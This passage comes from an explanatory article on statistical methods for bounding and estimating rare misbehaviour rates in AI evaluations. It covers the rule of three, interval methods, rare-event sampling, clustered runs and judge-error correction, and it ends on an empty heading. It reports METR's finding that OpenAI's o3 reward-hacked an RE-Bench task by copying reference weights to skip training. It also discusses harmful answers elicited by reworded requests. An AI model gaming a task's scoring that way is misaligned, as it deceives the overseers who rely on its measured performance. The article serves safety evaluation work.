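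Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Both approximations raise the bound slightly, so the rule is slightly cautious.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in medicine with their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, medical authors had discussed the rule as early as 1975, and its origin is unknown. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or even no complications.

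In smaller samples, the 3/n rule overstates the bound. For 30 clean trials it gives 10% instead of the exact 9.5%, for 10 it gives 30% instead of 25.9%, and for 3 it gives 100% instead of 63%. Richard Browne, in a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead. He found the 1.7 by numerical search, and the result is within about 1% of the exact bound for 3 or more trials.

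Any calculator can evaluate the exact formula, so the approximations are mainly useful for mental arithmetic. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that a zero-event formula is more flexible than the rule of three because it works at any confidence level. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the bound for 0 of 40 trials rises to 10.9%.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

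The upper limit for 0 of 40 depends on the method and on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. The last column shows what the two-sided limit approaches as the number of trials grows.

| Method | One-sided 95% bound | Upper limit of two-sided 95% interval | Two-sided limit, large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.2% | 8.8% | 3.69/n |
| Wilson | 6.3% | 8.8% | 3.84/n |
| Agresti-Coull | 7.6% | 10.4% | 4.64/n |
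| Mid-P | 5.6% | 7.2% | 3.00/n |
| Jeffreys | 4.7% | 6.0% | 2.51/n |
| Credible, uniform prior | 7.0% | 8.6% | 3.69/n |

The two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025 instead. The logarithm of 0.025 is −3.69, which is why about 3.7/n replaces 3/n.

Coverage depends on what the testers would have done after every possible count, so a clean test doesn't justify dropping the allowance for error on the low side, even though an interval that starts at zero can't lie above the true rate. Suppose a team uses the two-sided interval whenever it sees an event but switches to the one-sided bound after a clean test. If the true rate is 7.3%, 4.8% of tests are clean, and the resulting bound of 7.2% falls just below the true rate. Another 2.4% of tests produce 7 or more events, and those intervals lie entirely above 7.3%. The team therefore misses the true rate more than 7% of the time while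 claiming 5%. To use 3/n, testers should choose a one-sided bound before seeing the results.

*Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* mistakenly describes 3/n as the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval and calls it conservative. In large samples, 3/n is nearly a fifth below the two-sided limit.

With no events, Wilson's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which for 40 trials is 3.84/43.84 = 8.8%. This happens to be close to the Clopper-Pearson limit at this sample size. Wilson's limit is slightly lower for tests somewhat smaller than 40 trials and higher from 46 trials on.

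The Jeffreys limit is the lowest in the table because the Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on rates near zero. As a one-sided bound, it fails too often to support a safety claim. A model whose true rate is just above 4.7% shows no events in 40 trials 14.8% of the time, and in each of those tests the 95% bound falls below the true rate.

### Priors for a behavior nobody has seen

The choice of prior matters more when there are no events. For 0 of 40, the uniform prior gives a one-sided bound of 7.0%, about 1.5 times the Jeffreys bound. Under Haldane's Beta(0, 0) prior, which statisticians have also called noninformative, even one trial without the behavior puts all the posterior probability on a rate of exactly zero.

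A Beta(1, b) prior has the same effect on the bound as b extra clean trials. After n clean trials, the posterior is Beta(1, n + b), and its 95% bound is about 3/(n + b). Browne's letter credits this Bayesian rule of three to Jovanovic and Levy (1997). The Beta(1, 25) prior, which counted an earlier model's results at a quarter of their weight, lowers the bound for 0 of 40 to 4.5%, as if the new model had passed 65 trials.

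*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warned that default priors can produce misleading predictions. For example, after 40 clean trials, the uniform prior gives a 51% probability that the next 40 will also be clean, while the Jeffreys prior gives 71%. Both priors give a probability above 99% of at least one event in the next million uses. That near-certainty comes mostly from the priors, because 40 trials can't distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

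Suppose an analyst thinks the model may be incapable of the behavior, and so starts with a 50% probability that the true rate is exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over all rates. After 40 clean trials, the probability of a zero rate rises to 97.6%, and the probability of any event in the next million uses is 2.4%. The same 40 trials therefore support opposite predictions, depending on a prior that the trials can hardly test.

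Using the bound as an estimate of the rate can also mislead. Regulators apply the rule of three to side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on the market, and the drug-safety review notes that this can make them look more frequent than they are. If none of 300 trial participants had the side effect, the rule gives a frequency of 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

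Solving the exact formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bound the rate below p:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

The table also shows how many trials are needed if one event occurs.

| Bound on the true rate | No events, 95% | One event, 95% | No events, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |

Reducing the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 trials for a detector of AI-written text, where an event is a false alarm on a human-written document. The paper stresses that the bound does not predict zero errors in later use.

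Accepting a lower confidence level reduces the number of trials needed. At 90% confidence, 45 trials without the behavior are enough to put an upper bound of 5% on its rate, according to *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026). In the same paper's table, the 90% bound for 100 trials is 2.3% if the behavior never appeared and 3.8% if it appeared once.

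These are the smallest tests that can support a claim, and a fairly safe model may still fail them. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit the developer wants to show, 299 trials will all be clean only 22% of the time. The chance of a clean result reaches 90% only when the true rate is about 0.035% or less. A developer who expects a rate near the limit should plan a larger test that can support the claim even if a few events occur.

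Covering several claims with one 95% guarantee also takes more trials. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares 315 rules for deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer, and divides the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound equally among them, so each rule gets 0.05/315. Showing that a rule's error rate is below 5% then takes 171 accepted answers without an error, compared with 59 for a single rule chosen in advance. By the same calculation, a developer who wants 95% confidence that ten behaviors all have rates below 5% needs 104 trials for each behavior in which it never appears.

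### From a bound to a million uses

With an upper bound of 7.2%, the behavior could occur up to 72,000 times per million uses on average. Even after 2,995 trials without the behavior, the upper limit is still an average of 1,000 times per million. The same results are also compatible with no events at all. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule of three similarly, noting that after no events among n patients, three events among another n would be quite possible.

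Very low rates matter in large deployments. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behavior that appears once per million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without the behavior.

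The conversion is valid only if the deployment resembles the test. Users may write prompts that the testers didn't try, and 40 clean runs on a few scenarios are weak evidence about other scenarios. Even rewording a request can change the risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, generally without changing the meaning. For one request to the model Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. A thousand trials of the original wording alone would probably have produced no harmful answers.

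A clean result also depends on how well the testers looked, since a trial counts as clean if the judge misses the misbehavior. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies that report no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

### Importance sampling

When the true rate is far below 1/n, plain sampling usually finds nothing. Importance sampling draws answers from a modified model that misbehaves more often. To correct for the modification, it weights each misbehaving answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers sampled.

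Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 runs and the modified model gives it in 10% of runs. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001. In 500 samples from the modified model, the answer appears about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0001/500, or one in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about a million runs to produce ten occurrences.

Angell and colleagues modify a model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They can keep the modified model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first part of the answer. On tests of harmful requests and other misbehavior, their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples,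 whereas 500 plain samples would contain no events 95% of the time.

Their plain-sampling results also show how much a single run can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The evidence for the method's accuracy is weaker at very low rates. The reference rates came from 10,000 plain samples per request, and the comparison excluded requests whose samples contained no harmful answer. A reference rate of 0.1% means only ten harmful answers, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.048% to 0.18%. The researchers report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which plain sampling could not realistically check. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single-turn requests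 to models that don't write out intermediate reasoning.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the modified model misses some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose the original model can misbehave in two ways, each with probability one in a million. The modified model produces the first in half its runs and the second almost never. Nearly every set of 500 samples then gives an estimate of about one in a million, half the true rate, and the repeats agree so closely that the error is hard to notice. The average over endless repeats would still be correct, because the second misbehavior would occasionally appear with a much larger weight.

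In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a modified model to produce the event more often, while penalizing it for departing too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where they could best verify the true rates, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, with training included.

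The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates this accurate may be enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but they don't guarantee an upper bound. The binomial intervals don't apply to weighted samples, and the rule of three can't convert an estimate of zero from the modified model into a bound for the original.

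### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Splitting methods estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common steps. If an event requires six stages and each has a 10% probability once the previous one has happened, its overall probability is one in a million. Estimating six probabilities of 10% takes far fewer samples than waiting for the whole event to occur.

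The version used by Liu and colleagues samples only from the original model but concentrates on partial answers that look likely to become harmful. Suppose it starts 1,000 answers with equal weights, and after a few words 10 of them, with 1% of the total probability, look that way. The method copies these 10 until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.01/500, and thins the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.99/500. If 50 of the copied answers become harmful and no others do, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.01/500, or 0.1%. The estimate is correct on average however the method chooses which answers to copy, but a poor choice makes it noisier.

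In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text at a reference rate of 12.4 per million. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best version of the method averaged 12.9 per million across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 20. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would have a standard deviation of about 29, so the method was only about twice as efficient. Ranking partial answers by the harmfulness score alone was less efficient than plain sampling. The reference rate corresponds to 13 events in about a million samples, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 21 per million, so the close match between 12.4 and 12.9 is partly luck.

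*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations. The paper studies a narrower event, in which a random input makes a particular token the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers. The true rates, known from about 4 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance-sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero for the rarest tokens. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The splitting method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it relied on an approximate model of how the activations are distributed.

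Evaluators also split long tasks into milestones that an agent must reach in order. They start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and see whether it can reach the next one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

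The answer depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. At 97.5% confidence, the same 40 clean runs cover 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start (185 with a computer-assisted proof), but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

Testing the milestones separately gives a much tighter bound than testing the whole task. The agent failed all 40 attempts at each of the four milestones, so its success rate at each could be as high as 8.8%. If it must pass all four in a row, its chance of success is at most 0.088⁴, or 0.006%. With 40 failed runs of the whole task, the upper limit would be 8.8%.

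The extra strength comes from assuming that success at one milestone doesn't make success at the next more likely than the test indicated. If the agent occasionally finds an approach that solves all four milestones, its success rate on the whole task could be close to 8.8%. The researchers say their test does not check this assumption. The prepared states may also differ from those the agent reaches by itself.

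### Provable lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a way to prove that a rate is above zero even when sampling finds no events. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Any harmful branches it misses would only add to the total, so if the judge labels the branches correctly, the sum is a lower bound on the true rate and has no sampling error.

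The experiments gave each method a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals ran from zero to upper limits between 3.8% and 28.4%. The tree search usually found a positive lower bound, but the highest was only 0.00013%. Sampling gave an upper limit of 10% in that experiment, so the two methods together placed the true rate between 0.00013% and 10%. The search can raise the lower limit by finding more harmful branches, but lowering the upper limit by sampling takes more trials without a harmful answer.

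## What if the trials are not independent?

The ordinary binomial interval treats 40 runs as 40 separate pieces of evidence. But testers often get them from far fewer scenarios, for instance by running each of 4 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. This matters if the testers want to know the rate in the population that the scenarios came from, because the usual interval can then be two or three times too narrow. After 40 clean runs on 4 scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper bound might be about 24%, compared with 7.2% for 40 independent trials.

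### Three rates that a test can estimate

The simplest quantity to estimate is the misbehavior rate on one fixed prompt. The binomial interval is right for repeated runs of that prompt but does not apply to other prompts.

A second target is the average rate over a fixed list of scenarios. If scenario i has a true rate pᵢ and every scenario gets the same number of runs, the variance of the observed rate is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by the total number of runs. The binomial formula replaces that average with p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average rate. When the rates differ, p̄(1 − p̄) is larger, so the binomial interval is somewhat too wide.

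In this case, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval still contains the average of the unequal rates at least 95% of the time, as Mattner and Tasto (2014) proved in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*. The one-sided bound after zero events also holds, because unequal rates never make zero events more likely than equal rates with the same average. Mattner and Tasto found that the one-sided lower limit after exactly 1 event needs a small correction. For 40 trials it should be 0.125%, not 0.128%, and without the correction coverage can fall to 94.9%. They also give a two-trial counterexample showing that Sterne's interval doesn't always keep its guarantee when the rates differ.

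Unequal numbers of runs can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one of 4 scenarios gets 37 runs and the others get one each. The three single runs then have three quarters of the weight in the average of the four observed rates. If the true rates are equal, the standard error of that average is 2.75 times what the binomial formula gives for 40 runs.

The third target is the rate in a wider population of scenarios, and the binomial interval can miss it every time. If 10% of the scenarios in the population always trigger the misbehavior and the rest never do, a test with ten runs on each of 4 random scenarios can produce only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 events. After 0 events, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 8.8%, and after 10 it starts at 12.7%. No possible result gives an interval that contains the true rate of 10%, so the coverage is zero.

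### When all three events come from one scenario

Suppose the 3 events in 40 trials came from four scenarios with ten runs each, and all 3 occurred in the same scenario. If all four scenarios had the same true rate, 3 events would all land in one scenario only 4.9% of the time, so the rates probably differ.

The events all occurred in one scenario, in 3 of its 10 trials, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 10.8% to 60.3%. Each of the other scenarios had 0 events in 10 trials, which gives an upper limit of 27.8%.

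Suppose the true rates in these 4 scenarios are 30%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and we want to estimate their average. The standard error of the overall rate is then 3.6 percentage points, a little below the 4.2 points that the binomial formula gives.

For the wider population, the evidence is four observed rates: 30%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Their standard deviation is 15 points, so the standard error of their mean is 15/√4 = 7.5 points, nearly twice the binomial figure. This estimate of the standard error is itself unreliable because it comes from only four values.

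### Correlation and effective sample size

The correlation within scenarios, written r, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. A single run has a total variance of p(1 − p), where p is the population rate, so

r = (variance of the scenarios' true rates)/(p(1 − p))

Statisticians call r the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate and 1 if every scenario either always or never triggers the misbehavior. If one run of a scenario shows the misbehavior, the probability that another run of the same scenario will show it is p + r(1 − p), where p is the population rate. With p = 7.5% and r = 0.3, that is 35%.

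With m runs per scenario, the variance of one scenario's observed rate has two parts. The part from differences between scenarios is r × p(1 − p), and repetition doesn't reduce it. The part from randomness between runs is (1 − r) × p(1 − p)/m. Adding them gives

p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The last factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect, which Anglin traces to a 1965 book by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Clustering multiplies the binomial variance by this factor. If scenarios get different numbers of runs, the average is a reasonable approximation for m. For a fixed list of scenarios, the corresponding factor is 1 − r, so the same binomial interval can be too wide for the rate on that list and too narrow for the rate in a wider population of scenarios.

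Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 40 runs carry as much information about the population rate as 40/3.7 = 10.8 independent trials. The table compares different ways of spreading 40 runs across scenarios, with the same correlation. The last column uses the effective sample size as n in the exact formula for zero events, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

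| Scenarios × runs | Design effect | Effective sample size | One-sided 95% bound after 0 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 1.0 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 20 × 2 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 9.3% |
| 8 × 5 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 15.2% |
| 4 × 10 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 24.2% |
| 1 × 40 | 12.7 | 3.1 | 61.4% |

Running the same 4 scenarios more often helps little, because the effective sample size can't exceed 4/0.3 = 13.3 however many runs the testers add. This kind of limit can be severe. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten repeated language-model ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

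The 24.2% bound is approximate because the chance of a clean test depends on the full distribution of scenario rates, not only on r. With r = 0.3, the exact bound is 16.5% if the rates follow a beta distribution, and 25.1% if some scenarios never trigger the misbehavior and the rest share a single rate.

A clean test also contains no information about r, so testers have to assume a value or use one from other tests. Counting each scenario as a single trial avoids this problem. A scenario's chance of giving ten clean runs is at most its chance of giving one, so 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 52.7% is a valid 95% bound for 4 randomly drawn scenarios, whatever the correlation. A developer who wants the 7.2% bound without assuming anything about r needs 40 scenarios.

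### How strong the correlation is in practice

On coding tests, the correlation within problems can be much higher than 0.3. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74.

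The researchers found that the usual Wilson interval from a model's 495 pooled runs was about half as wide as it should have been for the average over new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the average over the fixed set. Both errors match the formulas. With r = 0.74 and five runs per problem, the correct interval should be √(1 + 4 × 0.74) ≈ 2.0 times as wide as the Wilson interval for new problems, and √(1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.5 times as wide for the fixed set.

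At that correlation, 40 clean runs on 4 scenarios have an effective sample size of 5.2, and the bound rises to 44%. But rates of rare misbehavior may vary between tasks differently from success rates on programming problems. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably lower the correlation by making the models' answers more random. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, the correlation depends both on how much the tasks differ and on how consistently the agent behaves, so testers can't assume that it carries over to another set of tasks.

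Some misbehavior varies widely between tasks. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In June 2025, the nonprofit METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks.

That task asks the model to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same. A model can cheat by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent tester found reward hacking in 10 of 10 runs of the unmodified task with o3, and in 3 of 10 after adding an instruction. The first result gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 69% to 100%. The binomial interval is appropriate here because it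 estimates the rate on one fixed task.

Repeated runs of a few tasks would be a poor basis for an interval on o3's rate of misbehavior across tasks in general. A team that ran 4 tasks ten times each would see at least 10 events if o3 misbehaved in every run of one of them, but probably none if all 4 had rates near HCAST's average. The result would depend mainly on which tasks the team picked.

### Clustered standard errors

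Miller's guide recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. Treating each scenario as a group, the analyst adds up the differences between its runs' scores and the overall rate, then squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the total number of runs.

In the example, the overall rate is 0.075, so ten runs would produce 0.75 events on average. The scenario with 3 events is 2.25 above this, and the other three are 0.75 below. The squares of these four differences add up to 6.75, and (√6.75)/40 gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is 7.5% plus or minus 12.7 points, or −5.2% to 20.2%.

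Miller describes the method as a "sliding scale". If runs within a scenario always agree, each scenario counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error. With only a few scenarios, though, the formula is an unreliable guide to where a test falls on that scale. If the 3 events had occurred in three different scenarios, the clustered standard error would be 2.2 points, about half the binomial one. After zero events it is zero, so the interval has no width, like the Wald interval. Clustering also makes tests with no events more common. At a true rate of 7.5%, 40 independent trials produce no events 4.4% of the time, but ten runs on each of 4 scenarios produce none 27% of the time if the scenarios' rates follow a beta distribution with r = 0.3.

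Even a dozen clusters may be too few. In simulations of regression models with 12 clusters, *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) found that intervals using the coarsest clustering always had coverage below 95%, which it calls unsurprising with so few clusters. The right level of clustering may also be coarser than the scenario. If 40 prompts are rewordings of 4 templates, the template is the cluster, and running each prompt only once doesn't make the trials independent.

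Replacing 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution allows for the small number of clusters. For 4 scenarios the multiplier is 3.18, and with the standard error of 7.5 points, the interval runs from −16% to 31%. This width better reflects the uncertainty, but the negative lower limit is impossible and the method still fails when there are zero events.

Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole scenarios instead of single runs. In the example it gives an interval of 0% to 22.5%, because the one scenario with events appears between zero and four times in each resample. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed.

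### Exact limits with an effective sample size

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each neighborhood. In 1998 Korn and Graubard proposed a simple modification of the binomial interval in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. It puts the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula and scales the number of events down to keep the observed rate the same. Neither number has to be whole, since the beta distribution accepts fractions:

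```python
from scipy.stats import beta

k, n, m, r = 3, 40, 10, 0.3       # events, runs, runs per scenario, correlation
n_eff = n / (1 + (m - 1) * r)     # 10.8
x = n_eff * k / n                 # 0.81
beta.ppf(0.025, x, n_eff - x + 1) # 0.001
beta.ppf(0.975, x + 1, n_eff - x) # 0.396
```

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the interval for misbehavior in 3 of 40 trials is 0.1% to 39.6%. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* makes a similar substitution in Wilson's equation, which gives 1.1% to 36.1%.

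Estimating the correlation from the test itself adds more uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues' method takes the variance of the scenarios' observed rates and subtracts the variation expected from randomness between runs. For counts of 3, 0, 0 and 0 in four scenarios, it gives r = 0.22. For counts of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the estimate is negative, and analysts would normally treat it as zero. Four scenarios are too few to distinguish a correlation of zero from one of 0.5.

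Korn and Graubard's full method therefore shrinks the effective sample size further when there are few clusters. In the example, a standard error of 7.5 percentage points corresponds to 12.3 independent trials. The adjustment multiplies this by the squared ratio of two t multipliers, (2.02/3.18)² = 0.40, which leaves 5 effective trials. The interval then runs from nearly zero to about 60%. The statistical package SAS applies the adjustment by default, according to *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*. If no events occur, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined, so the analyst must again get a correlation from elsewhere.

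### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

The beta-binomial model describes the spread of rates directly, by assuming that each scenario's rate comes from a beta distribution whose mean is the population rate p and whose parameters sum to (1 − r)/r. Each scenario's events then follow a binomial distribution with its own rate. With a prior on p, the counts give a credible interval for p. For counts of 3, 0, 0 and 0, a uniform prior and r fixed at 0.3, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 32%. If r is 0.6, the upper limit rises to 47%.

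The model also estimates a rate for each scenario. If the population rate is 7.5% and r is 0.3, the estimate is 26% for the scenario with 3 events in ten runs and 1.4% for each scenario with no events. This is called partial pooling, because each estimate combines the scenario's own runs with results from the other scenarios.

Hierarchical models extend the idea to further levels, such as runs within scenarios and scenarios within types of misbehavior. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute provide software for fitting these models and recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But the analyst must choose priors, and with 4 scenarios the prior on the correlation largely determines the upper limit. NIST found that a related class of models gave narrower intervals for the population rate than simple averages did, but required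 more assumptions about the data.

Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods on simulated clustered tests. They drew an overall rate for each model uniformly from 0 to 100%, then drew each cluster's rate from a beta distribution around it. They also varied the correlation within clusters, and on average half of the tests had a correlation above 0.59. Only a credible interval from the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors both had the wrong coverage in small tests.

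The comparison favors the credible interval, as in the paper's simpler simulations, because the interval's priors were the distributions that generated the data. The paper says no frequentist methods designed for such data were readily available, and it did not test Korn and Graubard's method. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a small clustered test requires a Bayesian interval.

### More scenarios or more runs

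No method can recover information about scenarios the testers never tried. If writing scenarios takes no effort, the best way to estimate the rate across a population of scenarios with 40 runs is to draw 40 scenarios at random from it and run each one once. Handwritten scenarios are seldom a random sample, and even Zhou and colleagues took the most recent programming problems instead of sampling at random.

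When good scenarios are expensive, some repetition is worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per scenario that gives the most precision for a fixed budget, which in terms of r is

√((1 − r)/r × cost of a scenario/cost of a run)

If writing a scenario uses as much of the budget as ten runs, this gives about 5 runs per scenario for r = 0.3 and 2 for r = 0.74. On their programming problems, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly because with single runs you can't separate the variation between problems from the model's own randomness.

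## What if labels are wrong, or testing stopped or was reported selectively?

A result of 3 in 40 usually means that a judge, often another language model, flagged 3 of 40 transcripts. If the judge catches 80% of real events and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean trials, correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate from 7.5% to 3.3%, and the 95% interval reaches zero. The interval also changes if the testers stopped because they had just seen a third event, or if they ran 20 scenarios and published only the worst one.

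### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a trial in which the misbehavior occurred. Its specificity is the probability that it clears a trial in which the misbehavior did not occur, so its false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. If the true rate is p, the share of trials that the judge flags is on average

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

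The first term counts real events and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For 3 flags in 40 trials, the corrected rate is (0.075 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.025/0.75, or 3.3%. At that true rate, 40 trials would produce on average 1.1 correct flags and 1.9 false alarms.

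If the judge's error rates are known, the same formula corrects the interval's limits. The Wilson limits of 2.6% and 19.9% become −3.2% and 19.8%, and since a rate can't be negative, the corrected interval runs from 0% to 19.8%. It includes zero because false alarms alone could explain the result, as this judge would flag 3 or more of 40 trials with no misbehavior 32% of the time. The upper limit hardly moves because at a true rate of 20%, the judge would miss misbehavior in 4% of all trials and raise false alarms in another 4%, so the two errors cancel.

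The estimate can be negative. If the judge flags only 1 of 40 trials, the formula gives −3.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which is reasonable, but that zero is not evidence that the behavior never happens, because the corrected upper limit for 1 flag is still 10.5%.

### Why false alarms matter most for rare behavior

Correcting for labeling errors can change the estimated rate of a common behavior very little and that of a rare one a lot. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity to look for security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents. The correction raised the estimated share of skills with flaws only from 26.1% to 26.5%. With the same classifier, an observed rate of 7.5% would fall to 2.2%.

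Missing a fifth of the events lowers the measured rate by a fifth, however rare the events are. False alarms can raise the rate by a much larger proportion, because nearly all trials are clean and each clean trial can produce one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the social media company Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false.

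Testers also have to estimate the false-alarm rate, usually from a small set of transcripts that people have checked. If a judge raises no false alarms on 50 clean transcripts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 5.8%. At that rate, it would flag 3 or more of 40 clean trials 41% of the time. Testers therefore can't conclude that the three flags are real just because the judge raised no false alarms in 50 checks.

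*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) gives a medical example of about this size. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the test's specificity, which researchers had estimated from only 32 people without HIV. The problem can persist with larger counts. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reports that a true rate of 0% remained plausible in a Santa Clara antibody survey that found 50 positives, because the test's false-positive rate was uncertain.

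Some safety judges raise many false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, reports that people checked a judge's labels on 500 responses and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. The false-alarm rate was therefore at least 8.6%, enough to produce more than three flags in 40 clean trials on average. All 43 responses began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related content, such as why the request was dangerous, so a person reading them would quickly notice the error.

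### Reading the flagged transcripts

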